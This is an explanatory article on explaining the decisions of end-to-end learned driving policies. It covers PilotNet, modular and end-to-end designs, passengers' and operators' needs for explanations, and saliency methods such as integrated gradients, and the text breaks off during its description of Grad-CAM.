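# Explaining the Decisions of End-to-End Learned Policies in Safety-Critical Settings

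## How an end-to-end policy turns sensor data into action without giving reasons

In control and machine learning, a policy is any rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An end-to-end learned policy is a neural network that takes in raw sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle or a planned path. It is called "end-to-end" because engineers train the network as one piece, from sensor to action, without prescribing the steps in between. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, counts as end-to-end any "fully differentiable" program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. Differentiable means that calculus can trace an error in the output back to every adjustable number in the program, which makes training in one piece possible.

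End-to-end policies date from the 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network with 30 hidden units that steered a vehicle using low-resolution images and a coarse range finder. Much larger networks now steer cars through ordinary traffic, and researchers train others for robots and aircraft. A wrong action in these settings can kill someone, so passengers, engineers, regulators and accident investigators may need to know why a network produced a particular action. But the network outputs only the action unless its developers have designed it to provide more.

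### One steering decision in PilotNet

The chipmaker NVIDIA revived the idea with faster hardware and far more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network, later named PilotNet, to steer using images from a single forward-facing camera. The network only steered, and on the first test car ordinary adaptive cruise control controlled speed (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*).

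Suppose the car is approaching a left-hand bend. The software takes a wide strip of the camera image, splits it into one plane for brightness and two for colour, and passes these through nine layers. The first layer only rescales the pixel values by a fixed formula. The next five are convolutional layers. Each slides small grids of weights over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each spot matches them, producing grids of numbers called feature maps. The weight grids are five by five in the first three convolutional layers and three by three in the last two. The final three layers are fully connected, which means every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs from the layer before. The last layer outputs a single number.

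That number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives −0.02, the same bend to the right gives +0.02, and a straight road gives 0. If the output were r itself, it would have to be infinite on a straight road. The system repeats the calculation 30 times a second. It uses about 250,000 adjustable weights and about 27 million connections. There are far more connections than weights because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole picture.

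The weights come from recorded driving. By March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of video, matched to the steering that the human driver applied at each moment. At the ten frames a second that they sampled, 72 hours would give some 2.6 million pictures from one camera, though they kept only the stretches where the driver was following a lane. Training then adjusts the weights to make the average of

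(f(x) − a)²

as small as possible, where x is a picture, f(x) is the network's output for that picture and a is the recorded steering. The team added pictures altered to look as though the car had drifted or turned away from its lane, each paired with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. Without them the network would have seen only good driving, and small errors would have carried the car slowly off the road.

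The network worked well for its time. On a typical drive from the team's New Jersey office, it steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway with no intervention. When the researchers looked at the first two sets of feature maps for a picture of an unpaved road, they could make out the road's edges, although nobody had labelled edges for the network. For a picture of a forest, the maps held mostly noise. So some of the network's internal features do correspond to roads. But Bojarski and colleagues also point out that the parts that extract features cannot be clearly separated from the parts that steer. The designers had meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to steer, but training did not enforce that division.

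### From a steering angle to a planned path

By 2020 PilotNet output a planned path, which a separate control system turned into steering, and many current models do the same. The path is usually a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach at fixed future times. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a set of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, one per time step. Twenty such waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, would describe the next five seconds in forty numbers.

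*FROST-Drive* (2026) presents a model simple enough to follow from one end to the other. Its inputs are pictures from several cameras, a coarse driving intent (such as "turn left here"), and the car's present and recent states, such as position and speed. A vision encoder turns each picture into a long list of numbers. The designers took this encoder from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and froze it, so its weights stayed fixed while the rest of the model learned to drive. A second network merges the lists from the different cameras, and a third adds the intent and the car's own motion. A decoder then produces the future waypoints. Anyone who wants to know what this policy responds to must therefore consider both the driving training and the encoder's earlier training, which used data chosen to teach a network about pictures and language.

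Such an output contains no explicit brake command. At constant speed, the waypoints are evenly spaced along the road. When the policy slows the car, the gaps shrink, and a downstream controller converts the shrinking gaps into brake pressure. Explaining why the car braked therefore requires explaining why the policy produced forty numbers that placed the waypoints slightly closer together than they might have been.

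*AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source model from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, follows much the same pattern, with a detailed map and a route added to the camera input. Its scores come from recorded drives, and its developers have not yet demonstrated validated driving with the model in control.

In 2016, NVIDIA used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human actions. This works best in situations with many recorded examples, which rare situations lack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a two-step method that developers now commonly use. Imitation first produces a policy that drives like a competent person. Reinforcement learning then lets the policy act, often in simulation, and adjusts it according to a reward, which is a score for the outcome. The reward might increase with the safety margin and smoothness,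 and decrease whenever a human has to intervene.

Combining imitation with reinforcement is fairly new as standard practice. In the 2024 version of their survey, Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driving policy trained by reinforcement alone that could compete with imitation. They suspected that rewards give too weak a signal to train the deep networks that process images, but noted that reinforcement could refine a network already trained by imitation. A year later, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, described this kind of refinement, using a loop of rewards and penalties in simulation.

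### What a modular system leaves in the log

The older way to build a self-driving car is the modular system, a chain of separate parts. In Nebot and Berrio Perez's description, one part gathers sensor data and another locates the car on a map. Perception detects and classifies nearby objects, prediction forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

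Each part passes the next an output that a person can read, typically a box around an object or a forecast path, and engineers can log all of these outputs. After an unexpected stop, the log might show that the perception part labelled an object 14 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the prediction part forecast a step into the road within two seconds, and the planner slowed the car to let the pedestrian cross. If the object was a letterbox, the engineer knows to repair the perception part. Because the planner received only these readable outputs, whatever caused its decision must be among them.

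This is not a complete explanation either, because the perception part is often a neural network itself, and the log does not record why it classified a letterbox as a person. But it does narrow the question down, which is very useful when something has gone wrong. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, said in a talk reported by Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company once worked this way because it made debugging easier.

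Developers gave up some of that convenience for performance. According to Chen and colleagues, errors accumulate from part to part, and each part has its own target. A detector, for example, is trained to find as many objects as possible rather than to help the car drive safely. Information is also lost between parts. A box labelled "pedestrian" omits which way the person is looking, unless a programmer chose to include it. An end-to-end network instead passes long lists of learned numbers from layer to layer, and training shapes them to reduce the final error.

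### Readable parts, and the cars now on the road

An end-to-end system can still have parts that people can inspect. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training rather than a design, so a network can have distinct modules and still learn as one piece if error signals travel through all of them. Some designs output detections or a map alongside the path. Others learn a penalty for each place the car might go, sample many candidate paths and choose the one with the lowest penalty, which leaves a table of penalties that people can inspect.

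Waymo's model is the best-documented case in commercial service. One component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data and outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, the learned lists of numbers just described. A vision-language model processes the scene as a whole. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes "rationales" among this model's outputs, so the design already includes text that gives reasons. A decoder uses the outputs of both components to produce the car's trajectory and predict what other road users will do. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it.

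Engineers can test the object list against a scene whose contents they know, which is an advantage over a single closed network. But the decoder receives the embeddings as well as the objects. If the list contains a cyclist and the car slows down, the cause may be the cyclist or something in the embeddings that is not on the list. Unlike the modular log, the list does not guarantee that the cause is among the named items.

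Tesla went further towards a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that turns camera input into driving controls. They add that Tesla began a robotaxi pilot with the same approach in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. In a post reported by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy describes the training similarly and says Tesla has built tools to make the network easier to interpret, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D.

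Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz has agreed to start building Wayve's system into its cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026).

These companies still openly disagree about how much opacity is tolerable. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a stake in the argument, since any rule that demands more validation would favour the company with the longest record. But NVIDIA's engineers, who were on the other side of the argument, had conceded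 years earlier that such systems' decisions are hard to understand.

### Where the reasons go missing

The recordings contain drivers' actions but not their motives. A driver who eases to the left to pass a cyclist, a parked van or a puddle leaves much the same steering curve in each case. The formula that PilotNet's training minimises includes the picture x and the steering a, but not the driver's purpose. Elluswamy's example of what Tesla's network learns from people is the decision whether to drive around a puddle. The network may well learn that judgement, but only as behaviour, without the reason a driver could have given for it.

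Reinforcement learning does not supply the missing reasons. A reward is a single number that scores how things went. It can show that braking earlier scored better, but not why. Developers also train policies on the moments when a human supervisor takes over, but these show only that the supervisor objected to something, not what it was.

Training also doesn't label anything between input and output. PilotNet is trained to reduce its steering error, and it can use any internal arrangement that does so. Waymo has published little about its model, but if Understanding AI's account, which draws on an earlier Waymo research paper, is right, the model represents each object as a vector, a list of numbers whose format is determined by training, without anyone assigning or labeling their meanings. Some entries probably indicate whether the object is a fire engine or a tree trunk, and others might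 encode the position of a pedestrian's head and arms.

The calculation is also spread across many weights. Every unit in a fully connected layer draws on all the outputs of the layer below, and every small grid of weights in a convolutional layer is applied across the entire image. A shadow at the edge of the road thus enters many multiplications, and the same weights that respond to it also respond to kerbs, tyres and lane markings. Reading all of PilotNet's 250,000 weights would not explain its decisions. Current models are far bigger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, which the company compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

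Bojarski and colleagues concluded from this in 2020 that the complexity belongs to the task itself, and that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". They believe this from experience and have not proved it. Their claim covers only fine-grained explanation, so a coarse account of a decision might still be available.

The last difficulty, which would remain even if someone could read every unit, is that many different internal solutions fit the same data. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, but other differences matter. Suppose that in all the recordings where drivers braked for a parked van, the van also cast a dark shadow on the road. A network that brakes for vans and a network that brakes for shadows then make identical errors on those recordings, and so does any blend of the two.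 The training data therefore give no basis for choosing among them, and an engineer who looks only at the error cannot tell which one training produced. Chen and colleagues discuss the harmful outcome as causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that merely accompanied the right action.

NVIDIA's team had a similar problem before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had tuned PilotNet with recordings made on the demonstration course in the rain. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track. The team retrained the network on the spot with different lighting and different objects at the edge of the track, and the car then drove well for the whole event. They did not need to know which banner or patch of light had mattered to fix the problem.

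### A car that brakes for a shadow

Suppose that training has left a car with this braking rule:

b = 2.7 × min(1, 4s) + 0.3 × v

Here b is the braking in metres per second squared, s is the darkness of a shadow on the road and v is the nearness of a parked van, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The expression min(1, 4s) means the smaller of 1 and 4s, so the shadow's contribution grows until s reaches 0.25 and then stays constant. The case and its numbers are invented. The rule results from the network's weights; no programmer wrote it, and it is not stored anywhere as a formula.

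The car passes a van parked at the kerb, with a deep shadow across the lane. Both s and v are 1, so b = 2.7 + 0.3 = 3.0. At 50 km/h, braking this hard would stop the car in about 32 metres. The reader knows the formula, but the passenger, the manufacturer's engineer and the investigator who ask why the car braked do not. They have only the camera recording of the van and the shadow, and a braking trace showing 3.0.

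A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, run on a trained network to find out what it responded to. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes such a procedure for PilotNet, which highlights the regions of the camera image where the feature maps were most active and leaves the network unchanged. A policy is intrinsically interpretable if its makers built it so that people can read the steps to a decision directly. An expert system has this property because it follows a chain of if-then rules written in plain language. The invented car would have it too if its computer actually stored the braking formula and displayed s and v on request.

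An explanation can be convincing without being true, however it was produced. Most passengers would be satisfied to hear that the car slowed because a child might have stepped out from behind the van. That explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is nearly all wrong, since the van contributed 0.3 of the 3.0 and the rule contains nothing about children. "Mostly the shadow, and slightly the van" is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the decision. It describes a real fault in the car, and would probably sound like one to the passenger.

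The PilotNet study contains evidence about both plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Bojarski and colleagues observe that the highlighted objects, such as lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the roadside, "make sense" to a human, which supports plausibility. They also shifted the highlighted regions sideways in 200 test pictures without moving the background. The steering output changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, and much less when they shifted only the background. This result is evidence about faithfulness because it depends on what the network did, not on what people thought of the highlighting.

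## Deciding who needs an explanation, of what, and when

Before choosing an explanation method, it helps to settle who will use the explanation, what decision that person must make, how long they have and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a passenger, an engineer and an investigator may all ask why a car braked for a shadow, but they will use the answer differently. The engineer has to change something so that the car stops doing it, and learning that the car responded mostly to the shadow and slightly to a van is a good start. The passenger cannot change anything and probably only wants to know whether the car is about to hit something.

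The times below are rough estimates, and real cases vary a lot.

| User | Decision | Time available | Cost of error | What the answer must let the user do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, at the wheel during testing | Take over or not | A second or two | A collision, or a needless stop | Tell whether the car has detected the hazard and what it will do next |
| Passenger | Sit back, press the stop button or call for help | Seconds to minutes | Needless alarm, or misplaced confidence | Recognise whether the manoeuvre is a normal one |
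| Remote operator, who helps stuck cars from a control centre | Approve a way round, wait or send someone | Half a minute to several minutes | Blocked traffic, or a car sent into danger | See what is holding the car up and check it on the cameras |
| Engineer | Which data or part of the system to change | Days to weeks | The fault stays in every car that runs the software | Reproduce the failure and predict what a change will do |
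| Investigator | What caused the accident and what to recommend | Months or longer | The same accident happens again | Test the manufacturer's account against independent evidence |
| Regulator | Approve, restrict or withdraw the system | Weeks to months | An unsafe fleet on the road, or a safe one kept off it | Judge behaviour across many conditions |
| Injured party | Whether to claim, and against whom | Months to years | Lost compensation, or a claim against the wrong party | Understand the account and have an expert challenge it |

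One kind of error often does more harm than another. A safety driver who takes over needlessly spoils a test run, while one who wrongly leaves the car in control may kill someone, so a false but reassuring explanation is worse for that driver than no explanation. An engineer can consider several wrong explanations without causing harm, provided that tests expose them before anyone changes the software.

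*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine-learning methods for generating explanations are often designed for developers and regulators, and may not give passengers what they need.

### Six questions from DARPA

DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew up a list of users' questions when it began funding work on explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented six of them, and an update with the same title (Gunning, 2017) kept the wording unchanged. Each question needs a different kind of explanation, as the shadow-braking car shows.

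| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer for the shadow-braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The causes of one decision | Mostly the shadow, slightly the van |
| Why not something else? | A comparison with an alternative | Without the shadow, the car would have braked at 0.3 instead of 3.0 |
| When do you succeed? | Results across many conditions | It passes parked vans smoothly under cloud |
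| When do you fail? | The conditions that failures share | It brakes hard wherever a dark shadow crosses the lane |
| When can I trust you? | An estimate of reliability in the present situation | Less than usual in low sun |
| How do I correct an error? | A cause traced to something people can change | Add recordings of people driving over shadows without braking |

The answer to "When do you fail?" is a pattern across many drives, so studying one braking event cannot provide it. A detailed account of a single stop is therefore the wrong kind of explanation for a regulator. The question about correcting errors matters most to the engineer, but Gunning had end users in mind and listed it among the programme's aims with a "perhaps".

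### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, suggests that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. They often leave the alternative unsaid. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil, and an explanation that compares the two is contrastive.

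The foil determines which cause is worth mentioning. Suppose the passenger rode past the same van yesterday under cloud, and the car braked at only 0.3 metres per second squared. The shadow explains why it braked at 3.0 today rather than 0.3. Suppose also that an engineer has a recording from the same street with the shadow but no van, in which the car braked at 2.7. The van explains why it braked at 3.0 rather than 2.7. Both explanations are true, but each would be useless to the other person. A system that produces explanations therefore has to ask for the foil or guess it. For a passenger in a car that suddenly slows, "rather than carry on" is probably a safe guess.

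Miller also found that people want few causes. Any event has a huge number (the van's owner had to park there, the sun had to be shining), but people pick out one or two, often the unusual ones. They also tend to find a cause more satisfying than a statement of probability. Naming only one or two causes keeps an explanation short, but it lets the writer choose which to include. A writer with space for one cause could name the van, which contributed a tenth of the braking and sounds much more sensible than a shadow. The writer has to select causes by how much they contributed.

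There is some evidence from driving that contrast helps. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reports that Omeiza and colleagues found in 2021 that contrastive explanations improved participants' understanding the most. Gunning describes four modes of explanation from Raytheon BBN, a contractor in DARPA's programme. One is the rejection of alternatives, and the others are plain-language statements, pictures that highlight the relevant data, and example cases.

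### What to tell a driver

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested different messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked by itself in emergencies. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message, and another heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message. A third group heard both in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing. About a second separated the alert from the braking.

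Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard that message combined with the reason for braking. The researchers suspect that hearing only the announcement encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car was not controlling. Yet drivers liked the combined message least and preferred the reason alone.

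The safety result warrants some caution. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions. Even if the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would reach significance at the 1% level about 6% of the time. The finding also applies to people who share the driving, so it is more relevant to a safety driver than to a robotaxi passenger.

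In a later simulator study, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 drivers, who preferred more information but may have responded more slowly to road hazards when they got it. Koo's drivers had disliked the fuller message but driven more safely with it. It is hard to derive a rule about length from these results, but both are a good reason not to choose a message by asking drivers which one they like.

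### Before or after the action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied when a car explained its actions. Each of the 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated car that did all the driving. The car gave no explanation on one drive. On the others, it gave an explanation seven seconds before acting, gave one within a second after acting, or announced an action and then asked permission. A typical advance message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

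Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came before the action. But when the researchers pooled the drives with explanations before and after the action, trust was no higher than without an explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives. Asking permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that announced what it would do. The comparison was imperfect because each kind of drive had its own events. For example, the car that explained afterwards had to get round an abruptly stopped truck, unlike the car that explained in advance.

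Seven seconds is also a long time for an end-to-end policy, which may plan only about five seconds ahead and recalculate many times a second. Du and colleagues could announce the car's actions that early because they had scripted the events. A real car could announce a change of route seven seconds ahead, but not its response to a truck that its cameras cannot see yet. If the policy revises its plan before the car acts, the explanation will describe an action the car never takes.

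### What passengers ask for on the road

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, studied naturalistic driving in real vehicles because people in simulators know they are safe. They used mixed reality to overlay explanations on the passenger's view, and compared displays of what the car perceived, what it attended to, and both together, shown either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situational awareness without adding mental burden, even though it gave no underlying causes. Limiting explanations to risky moments seemed useful mainly when passengers had too much information.

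For *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues let passengers decide when they wanted an explanation. Twenty-nine people rode a 14.8-kilometre route in what they believed was a self-driving car, while a trained driver steered behind a partition. They could read, eat or use their phones, and had to say "now" whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing. They did so 4.5 times on average in about half an hour, though two passengers never asked and one asked 19 times.

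Stopping and slowing down together made up just over half of the actions people asked about. In 50.7% of requests, people wanted to know only what the car was doing, and in the other 49.3% they wanted both the action and its reason. They often wanted a reason for a stop or a change of speed, but usually not for a turn or a lane change. The most common reasons for stops and speed changes were traffic lights and traffic.

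Kim and Kim (2025) conclude from this line of work in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing "rather than why". That seems too strong, since nearly half of the requests in *TimelyTale* asked for the reason. They also find that displays of what the car perceives work better than abstract heatmaps of its attention, which fits the 2023 results.

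People probably want explanations more when a situation is risky. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving clips. People favoured explanations in near-crashes and emergencies, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024). People watching a clip are in no danger, though, so they may judge differently from people in the car.

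The newest of these experiments, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), concerns when to keep quiet. It put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a virtual car. On some rides, a voice commented on every event immediately. On others, it spoke immediately only about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a mild slowdown.

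Participants found the selective voice much less interruptive, rating it 2.14 on a seven-point scale against 3.71. Trust in its decisions about when to speak was almost the same (4.96 against 4.95), but usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. The silences caused this drop, with usefulness for the pedestrian crossing falling from 4.71 to 2.39, whereas the 20-second delays made no significant difference. Some participants took silence as restraint, while others worried that the car had missed the event. People who already trusted automated cars were much happier with the selective voice, so a single setting for everyone is probably a mistake.

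In all the simulator experiments with voice messages, the researchers scripted both the event and the message, so the messages were true. The results show how people respond to short, true explanations. A real policy may give a false explanation, and its passengers have no record of the true cause to check it against.

### Three seconds of reading

Suppose the screen in the shadow-braking car displays "Braking mostly for the shadow on the road, slightly for the van." That is faithful, and it is 12 words long. At an assumed reading speed of 4 words a second, it takes

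12 ÷ 4 = 3 seconds

to read. At 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, a car that keeps its speed covers 3 × 14 = 42 metres in that time. Braking at 3.0 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 33 metres, so it needs less road to stop than a person needs to read why.

The result is worse for a safety driver. If the driver reads the whole message, takes another second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 42 metres during the reading, 14 during the reaction and 14 during the braking. The total is 70 metres, compared with 28 without the message.

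Speech lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, but it is slower. At an assumed 2.5 words a second, the same message takes 4.8 seconds, or 67 metres. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and fits into the one-second gap that Koo and colleagues used, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, which is too long. These figures exclude the time needed to judge whether the message is right, and a driver without that time can only believe every message or ignore them all.

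### Aborting a drone mission

With more time, an explanation can change a decision, though it doesn't always. Take an invented case in which a learned policy is flying medicine to a remote clinic by drone and suddenly turns off the route. The operator has a minute to act. Aborting wastes the flight and delays the medicine, at a cost of €2,000. Letting the policy continue risks a drone worth €40,000. If p is the probability that continuing will end in a crash, aborting is cheaper on average when

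p × 40,000 > 2,000

which means whenever p is above 5%.

Suppose the operator initially puts p at 10% and so would abort without an explanation. If the explanation is that camera glare caused the turn, p might rise to 60%, and the operator would still abort. If the explanation is a strong headwind on the planned route, and a separate wind sensor confirms it, p might fall to 2%. The mission would then continue at an expected cost of €800, which is €1,200 less than aborting. An explanation has value to this operator at this moment only if it moves p across the 5% threshold.

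Suppose the headwind was real but the policy turned because of the glare. The operator continues, believing p is 2% when it is 60%, and the expected cost is €24,000 instead of €2,000. This one plausible but unfaithful explanation cancels the savings from about 18 good ones. The wind sensor did not help, because it confirmed only that there was wind, not that the wind had caused the turn.

Gunning allowed more time for explanation in DARPA's test problem for autonomous systems. An operator sends drones on simulated missions, receives an explanation of their behaviour in a review afterwards, and then decides which tasks to delegate to them in future.

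### During the drive and afterwards

People in a moving car need explanations they can take in almost at a glance, such as a display of what the car has detected and its planned path, or two or three words giving the reason when it stops or slows unexpectedly. Longer explanations can wait 20 seconds, or until the passenger asks. While the car is moving, a computer may be able to draw a saliency map, which shows how much a method attributes the decision to each part of the camera image. But someone then has to interpret the map, and the evidence from passengers so far favours plainer displays.

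Once the car has stopped, there is much more time. If it is stuck behind a van, a remote operator can ask why it does not go round and check the answer against the camera view before approving a new path.

Explanations that depend on repeated tests have to come after the drive. An engineer can rerun the policy on the same recording with the shadow removed, then with the van removed, and search thousands of other recordings for the same fault. Regulators need the results of that search, and investigators and injured parties need someone independent to be able to repeat the tests. These needs may differ from their legal rights.

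These later tests are possible only if the car kept the right records. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* suggests that cars could continuously record each action with its explanation, for forensic use. This log would show investigators what the passenger saw on the screen, which may be important. But if the screen gave the van as the reason, the log will too. To discover that the shadow was the cause, investigators need the original camera images and the exact version of the network that was driving.

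## Finding which parts of the input moved the decision

The engineer with the recording of the shadow and the van wants to know which of them made the car brake. A saliency map gives each part of the camera image a number for how much it contributed to the decision. The many methods for producing these maps calculate different things, and two of the best known give opposite results for the shadow-braking car.

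Every method explains a single number. PilotNet outputs one, but a policy that plans a path may output forty, and someone has to reduce them to one first. The distance the car plans to cover in the next five seconds is a sensible choice for explaining braking, while the sideways position of the last waypoint might be used to explain a swerve. These two choices could produce quite different maps for the same picture. Below, y is the chosen number and x is the picture.

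### The gradient blames the van

The simplest method measures how much y would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, written ∂y/∂xᵢ for pixel i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated it for each colour channel and gave the pixel the largest size among them:

creditᵢ = max over colours of |∂y/∂xᵢ|

In a linear model, where y is a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small changes to any one picture, and the gradient supplies the weights. Computing the map takes one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to trace an error back through the network, so it requires very little computation and leaves the user almost nothing to choose.

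Gradient maps carry real information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in photographs, even though their network was trained only on labels saying what each photograph showed. The method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, which was trained on marked object locations.

The shadow-braking car sets its braking b by the rule b = 2.7 × min(1, 4s) + 0.3 × v, where s represents the shadow and v the van. Both equal 1 at the moment of braking. For simplicity, this example uses s and v as the inputs instead of pixels. The shadow's term stops growing once s reaches 0.25, so making the shadow slightly lighter or darker doesn't change the braking, and its gradient is 0. The van's gradient is 0.3. A gradient map therefore highlights the van and leaves the shadow blank, although the shadow produced nine tenths of the braking.

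The calculation correctly measures the effect of a small change, but the engineer asked about the effect of the whole 3.0. This failure, called saturation, occurs when an input has already had its full effect and the output no longer responds to it. It probably matters most for strong cues, which engineers most want to find.

### Adding up the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by calculating the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a picture meant to contain no information, and blends it gradually into the real picture x. The credit for pixel i is

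creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the bracket is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the picture.

For the car, the baseline is s = v = 0, so s and v both equal α along the path. The shadow's gradient is 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 until α reaches 0.25 and 0 after that, so its credit is 10.8 × 0.25 = 2.7. The van's gradient is 0.3 throughout, so its credit is 0.3.

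The two credits add up to 3.0, exactly the difference in braking between the real scene and the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, and it is the main argument for the method. It means that the credits are in the units of the decision, here metres per second squared.

Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, because a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With ten steps, only the points at 0.1 and 0.2 fall on the steep part of the shadow's term. The shadow then gets 2.16 and the total is 2.46, which is 18% too low. With 50 steps the total is 2.89, less than 4% off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend adding steps until it is that close. One map therefore takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient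 map.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. The baseline supplies the foil, the alternative that people leave unstated when they ask why something happened. If the baseline already contains a medium shadow, with s = 0.5 and v = 0, the car brakes at 2.7 in the baseline too. The shadow's credit then drops to 0, while the van's stays at 0.3. Both this result and the earlier one are right, because the earlier one explains why the car brakes at 3.0 rather than 0, and this one explains why it brakes at 3.0 rather than 2.7.

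For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects. For this car, a black picture would be a bad choice because it looks like a road covered in shadow. The formula also multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel as black as the baseline gets no credit, even if it affects the network's output. Checking that the baseline's output is near zero, as they advise, would catch the mistake here, since the car would brake for the black picture. The check is less helpful for steering, where an output of zero is also a decision, to drive straight ahead.

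The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. It doesn't affect the attributions for this car, whose rule adds the two effects, but it does when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example y = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits all of the output to x₁, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half the credit. The researchers acknowledge that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

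Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that integrated gradients was the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Researchers are still looking for better paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). An investigator who receives an attribution map should therefore ask which baseline and path were used to make it.

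### Maps from the convolutional layers

Grad-CAM gives credit to feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, which still records where things are in the picture but responds to larger structures than edges. They average the gradient of y over each feature map Aₖ to get a weight wₖ, and then add up the weighted maps:

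wₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

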